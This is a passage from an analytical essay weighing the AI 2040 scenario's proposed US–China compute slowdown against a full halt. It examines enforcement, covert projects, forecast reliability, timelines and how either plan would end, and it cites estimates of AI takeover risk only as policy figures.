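China would also lose a larger share of its compute than the United States would. In the scenario, the United States has 35 percent of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20 percent. Of the reserves that survive, the United States has 80 percent and China 8 percent. Destroying everything else would reduce China from more than half of America's compute to a tenth, so if the United States cheated, China would damage its own position by carrying out the threat. A larger Chinese reserve would make the threat more believable, but it would also make it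 harder to win support for the deal in Washington.

Even without this imbalance, a government might hesitate to destroy so much of its own economy. Forethought suggests that as the compute overhang grew, highly reliable AI systems could attack data centres without human approval. This would prevent hesitation, but no person could then stop an attack triggered by a false alarm. A critic in the AI Futures Project discussion thinks China might refuse to sign for fear that an unstable American president would trigger the destruction.

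Readers have also raised practical objections. One noted that Mongolia's power grid has a capacity of only about two gigawatts. An *AI 2040* author replied that the builders would put up new power stations alongside the data centres. Another reader, quoted by Mowshowitz, could not imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres put there to be easy targets.

Even if both countries destroyed their new data centres as planned, they would still have their reserves of chips, a decade of published research and perhaps models as capable as top experts. They would also have ten years of safety research, which might make a new race less dangerous. Destroying the new chips would remove most of the compute overhang, but a country that wanted superintelligence would still have less work to do than when the agreement began in 2029.

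### How would either plan end?

Supporters of scaling often complain that a halt has no way to end. One of them argues that if an international body began to approve more capable models, it would be running something like Plan A, just later. Defenders of the MIRI proposal largely accept this. They say MIRI wants people to build superintelligence eventually and would leave the timing to officials who will know more than anyone does today.

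Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the halt. Alignment researchers would need a record of solving problems over several years, and experts would have to agree that their methods worked for superintelligence. The world would also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious development project that everyone could monitor. These conditions have no deadline. Critics worry that researchers could not meet them without studying more advanced AI. One defender replied that the international body could provide a large data centre to researchers who showed they needed it.

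Some supporters of a halt would use the time to make people intelligent enough to solve alignment themselves, for example through genetic engineering. In the AI Futures Project discussion, one of the scenario's authors estimated that greatly raising the whole population's intelligence would take at least 40 years, even if everything moved extremely quickly. A small group of exceptionally able researchers might appear sooner, but they could also build superintelligence faster.

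Plan A sets an end date only within its scenario, in which governments hand powers to AI systems around 2040. Someone still has to decide that the systems deserve those powers. Nate Soares of MIRI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects people who use AI to work on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest conclusion might be that superintelligence is too dangerous to build with modern methods, and he doubts that people would listen.

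Soares nevertheless thinks Plan A could produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S. A co-author of *AI 2040* agrees this is possible and thinks good evidence of misalignment could make the later halt more stable. But switching would be hard because by then there would be far more chips, governments would have very capable models to guard, and many voters might depend on income from AI. Moving from a halt to controlled scaling would be easier, provided the agreement lasted long enough.

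Lifland says that if the risk of breakdown were very low, he would rate the two plans about equally, and Plan S might be better. Even then, he would want governments to proceed to superintelligence within roughly 30 to 100 years, because pandemics, nuclear war and covert projects would remain dangers.

### Five well-used years or ten idle ones

A co-author of *AI 2040* argues that the number of years is a poor measure of a slowdown's success. The co-author gives these personal estimates of the chance of "a great future":

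| What happens | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|
| A well-run ten-year slowdown that follows Plan A | 95% |
| A crude ten-year slowdown, with strict limits on compute and no exceptions for safety research | 50% |
| No slowdown | 20% |

On these figures, ten years of crude slowdown add 30 percentage points, and running the slowdown well adds another 45. The figures are one person's judgement, with no published method, and that person helped design the plan that comes out best. Lifland's estimate of a 28 percent risk of AI takeover under Plan A is less optimistic, though it also covers less successful attempts at the plan. The 50 percent figure does not exactly describe the MIRI proposal or Plan S, since both could make exceptions for safety research.

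The first two estimates also assume that the slowdown lasts for ten years. If Plan A instead had an even chance of breaking down, and a breakdown left the world no better off than if it had never slowed, the chance of a great future would fall from 95 percent to about 58 percent, still higher than the 50 percent for a crude slowdown that was certain to last. But if a well-run Plan A offered only a 70 percent chance even if it lasted, the same calculation would give 45 percent, and the crude but durable slowdown would be better. The choice depends on how well governments would run Plan A as well as on how long it would last.

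The co-author gives three reasons why five well-used years might be worth more than ten idle ones. First, more capable AI could do much of the safety research. Second, researchers could study systems similar to those that will eventually be dangerous. If AI had been paused before the transformer was invented, researchers might have had to discard much of what they learned during the pause. Third, developers could use safer designs that need more compute, such as models whose reasoning people can read, because their competitors would have to use the extra compute too.

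How much AI would help depends on the share of the research it could do. Suppose AI could do half of the work almost instantly but none of the other half. Human researchers would need half as long to finish, so five years with AI would be worth ten without it. If AI could do 80 percent of the work, five years would be worth 25. If it could do only 20 percent, five years would be worth little more than six, and the ten-year halt would be better. Soares and other supporters of a halt expect AI to contribute little to the hardest parts, while *AI 2040* predicts that it will contribute a great deal.

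A badly run slowdown might do harm by using up the political support for a better one, letting rivals catch up and leaving behind a large stock of chips. The co-author still thinks a crude slowdown would probably be better than none, but is not certain.

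## How far can these forecasts be trusted?

The AI Futures Project's forecasters give an agreement about an even chance of breakdown or impairment within ten years. One author of *AI 2040* puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the deal in that time at about 20 percent. If the two risks are independent, the chance that an agreement avoids both is

(1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4

or 40 percent. The result is 56 percent if the breakdown risk is 30 percent, and 24 percent if it is 70 percent.

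Assuming that the two risks are independent is convenient but probably wrong. The discovery of a covert project could cause an agreement to break down, and that agreement would then count as both kinds of failure. Weak inspections and deep mistrust would also raise both risks. If every agreement overtaken by a covert project also broke down, those 20 percent would all fall within the 50 percent that did, and the other half would avoid both problems.

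The true figure could also be lower than 40 percent, because the published wording leaves unclear what the 20 percent is a share of. The team's 50 percent excludes covert projects that succeed while an agreement still holds. If the 20 percent covers only those projects, as a share of all agreements, the two risks don't overlap and add up to 70 percent, which leaves 30 percent. The result is 40 percent only if the 20 percent is a share of the agreements that would otherwise have survived.

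| Risk of breakdown or impairment in ten years | Chance of avoiding both problems if the risks are independent | If they never coincide | If they coincide as often as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 56% | 50% | 70% |
| 50% | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| 70% | 24% | 10% | 30% |

Errors in the breakdown estimate matter more than errors in the covert-project estimate. If the two risks are independent, adding ten percentage points to the central figure for breakdown risk lowers the chance of success by eight points, compared with five for the same change in covert-project risk. Even perfect inspections would raise the chance of success only to 50 percent.

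These figures also assume that governments sign a deal. *AI 2040* gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Multiplying that by the 40 percent chance that a signed deal works for ten years gives a 2 to 8 percent chance of both. The true chance is higher if the 5 to 20 percent estimate already refers to a deal that lasts.

Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even under Plan A. This is hard to reconcile with the other estimates. If 60 percent of agreements fail, and only failed agreements end in catastrophe, a 15 percent risk means that just a quarter of failures end that way. Lifland, however, puts the risk of an AI takeover in an ordinary race at 75 percent. Kokotajlo may be assuming that Plan A goes roughly as written, or he may disagree with Lifland. Either way, multiplying their estimates together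 as if one person had made them all is risky.

### Which assumptions matter most?

Nearly every estimate of ten years or more depends on **both the United States and China taking part**. If either refuses, the estimates for leads apply instead, and these are usually under a year and at most two or three years. Friedman points out that terms acceptable in Beijing may be unacceptable in Washington, which is one reason to doubt that both would join. Mowshowitz accepts that there may be no terms both could agree on, but adds that many agreements looked impossible until governments signed them.

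A participant in the AI Futures Project's online discussion objected that the scenario treats China as a single actor. A treaty might make ordinary Chinese people much richer but take some power away from Xi and his circle, who would have to sign it. Another participant replied that the alternative for China's leaders was to lose the race to superintelligence, but admitted that the leaders do not seem to see AI that way yet.

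The short estimates could also be too short if they are wrong about China. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He expects this to slow China as well, because so much Chinese progress builds on American work. If he is right, an American slowdown without a treaty could last longer than the current US lead suggests.

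The long estimates also assume that **the agreement starts before AI automates AI research**. In *AI 2040*, a new American president proposes the deal in 2029. Kokotajlo's median date for full automation is the end of 2028, about three weeks before that president would take office. By his forecast, the deal would more likely than not come after automation.

A late start would shorten almost all the long estimates. A covert project with half as much work left would need half as long, so the 12 years calculated for the scenario's 500,000 hidden chips would become six. Lifland's six-year takeoff would also be shorter, because part of it would already have happened. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose would be harder to inspect than if it had started early. The politics might improve, though, since leaders who had watched AI take over its own development would probably be more frightened.

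**The amount of hidden compute** affects both the 20 percent estimate of covert-project risk and Astral Codex Ten's deadline of a decade or two. Either figure could be too high or too low. If China hid 1.5 percent of the world's compute instead of 0.5 percent, a covert project might need three and a half years instead of seven and a half. If that doubled the risk to 40 percent, the chance of avoiding both problems would fall from 40 to 30 percent.

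The longest estimates depend most on **slowing algorithmic progress**. Even if strict rules on research held the yearly fall in the compute needed for dangerous AI to 1.5-fold, dangerous AI would need about 190,000 times less compute after 30 years. A halt of several decades therefore requires research on algorithms to stop almost completely, unless governments are also willing to remove most of the world's chips. *AI 2040* needs progress to be slow for only about a decade. If governments couldn't slow it for that long, its covert projects would speed up and the 20 percent would be too low. If most algorithmic progress turns out to depend on large training runs, limits on compute would do much to slow it, and all of these estimates would be too pessimistic.

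Finally, **leaders have to stay convinced of the danger**. If their fear faded enough to raise the risk of breakdown from 50 to 70 percent, the chance of avoiding both problems would drop to 24 percent, or lower if less frightened governments were more willing to cheat. A serious accident could make them more afraid. Mowshowitz uses Covid to show how quickly politics can change, since governments that would never have considered lockdowns in January 2020 imposed them within weeks. But most governments lifted those measures within two or three years, and an AI agreement would have to last much longer.

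### How good is the evidence?

The 50 percent and 20 percent forecasts come from two colleagues on the same small team. Someone with no information might also answer 50 percent to a yes-or-no question. Past treaties do little to narrow the range of plausible forecasts, since the record of nine agreements is compatible with a ten-year failure rate anywhere from 3 to 60 percent.

Greenblatt and Kokotajlo have good records as forecasters. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt ranked second of 413 entrants in forecasting AI in 2025, and an essay Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 describes 2026 remarkably well. But they earned these records by predicting AI progress and its effects. Predicting whether Congress and the Chinese leadership will keep a bargain takes different knowledge, and nobody has been able to practise on an AI treaty. If governments never sign one, nobody will learn whether 50 percent was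 right. If they sign in 2029, nobody can check the five-year forecast until 2034.

The authors' preferences probably don't explain their pessimism. A team that wants governments to adopt a ten-year plan has little to gain from saying that such plans fail half the time. However, the figure helps them argue against a full halt, and one co-author cites it as a reason to prefer Plan A to Plan S.

More forecasters from other fields would help. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) collects monthly forecasts about AI's capabilities, adoption and impact from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy. For example, the median expert expects AI to assist in 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, roughly four times the level when the panel answered.

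A similar panel, including arms inspectors, diplomats and specialists on Chinese politics, could forecast whether an AI agreement signed by 2030 would still limit training runs in 2035. Forecasters have already considered a comparable political question, the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. The most worried participants often mentioned the weakening of arms control agreements. One player recalled that AI agreements often broke down in war games, which fits the team's forecast but adds little to it.

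### What if superintelligence is not close?

A slowdown can only delay something that would otherwise have happened. If superintelligence would not have arrived before 2045, an agreement that ran from 2029 to 2040 could hold perfectly without delaying it.

Many critics of Plan A expect something like this. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Mowshowitz quotes, finds the scenario so implausible that he is "not sure where to start". The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks AI research has steeply diminishing returns, which would make runaway software improvement unlikely.

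*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil 2025) gives a more detailed argument. Erdil's median estimate is that AI will take about 20 years, until around 2045, to automate all the work people can do remotely. He gives a 30 percent chance that this happens within ten years. Superintelligence would presumably come no earlier than the full automation of remote work.

Erdil estimates that people around the world earn about $20 trillion a year from work they could do remotely. By his calculation, Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing at its early 2025 rate. He expected that growth to slow, as it did for internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew about ten times more slowly.

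He also doubts that AI could speed up its own development much without more chips, because researchers need compute for their experiments and do far more than write code. He gives only about a 10 percent chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress becomes ten times faster for a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubles. If he is right, a breakdown of the agreement would also be less dangerous than Forethought fears, because a country that left it could not pull far ahead in a few weeks.

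The 20-year estimate depends heavily on how quickly revenue growth slows. Erdil's middle forecast assumes that the growth rate falls by about 30 percent each time revenue doubles. A milder slowdown might not put full automation decades away, although Erdil says any slowdown would. Suppose revenue has to double seven more times and the first doubling takes a year. All seven would take about 26 years if the growth rate falls by 30 percent with each doubling, but only about ten years if it falls by 10 percent.

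Kokotajlo replies that people have often predicted that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, was about to hit a wall, and that researchers overcame each supposed barrier within a couple of years. He thinks the strongest remaining candidate for a barrier is that AI needs far more data than people to learn the same thing. This matters less for AI research, where developers can generate huge amounts of data. In the project's online discussion, one author accepted that investment in AI could collapse in the next few years but did not expect it, because companies seem close to automating their own research. Asked whether a data shortage might slow progress by 2030, an author said the team had considered adding data to its forecasting model but decided it probably wasn't worth including.

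The team's dates also change quickly. Kokotajlo forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The AI Futures Project reported that his median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, and that Lifland's moved by a similar amount. Each revision also changes the estimated delay from the same agreement.

Someone who sees even odds of superintelligence arriving in 2030 or well after 2040 should therefore cut the ten-year delay to an expected five years, before allowing for breakdown or cheating. Vitalik Buterin is in roughly this position. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he says he has no idea whether AI is a normal technology or superintelligence is coming in 2030. He would side with the plan's critics if he were confident of the first, and move closer to its authors if he were confident of the second.

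Buterin suggests that the two camps agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25 percent or an exceptionally severe pandemic. Critics would promise to become much more open to a slowdown if enough of these signs appeared within a set time, which they could accept because they expect the signs never to appear. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone could make such a promise binding, since developers have already passed many supposed red lines.

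### Is *AI 2040* a forecast or a recommendation?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticise the scenario before publication, calls it an optimistic forecast. He complains that readers cannot tell which events the authors want and which they included because nothing better seemed realistic. For example, he would prefer a much slower transfer of power to AI than the one in 2040. Mowshowitz says the authors would too, so the date in the title is neither what they predict nor what they most want.

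Ngo advised that the scenario drop every date after the deal begins, because the pace should depend on things nobody can foresee, such as progress in alignment and what citizens vote for. Mowshowitz disagrees. He thinks a story like this needs dates, and that if it had none, critics would have mocked that first. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, referred Ngo to a supplement that separates the hopeful parts of the scenario from the realistic ones.

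Ngo's criticism matters most to readers who cite *AI 2040* as evidence that a slowdown would last ten years. Its authors chose that length for a plan they consider "plausible enough to aim for", and they separately forecast only an even chance that such a deal would work for that long.

Ngo also thinks the paper exaggerates the rivalry between the United States and China. He expects AI to cause so much political trouble inside both countries that their leaders will become cautious for their own reasons. A slowdown would then depend less on trust between the two governments, and the 50 percent estimate for the risk of breakdown might be too high. Larsen answers that people in Washington already think of AI as a race, and that a plan has to acknowledge this. Ngo's argument is also weaker for China, where, as he admits, AI could help the government hold on to power through surveillance and censorship.
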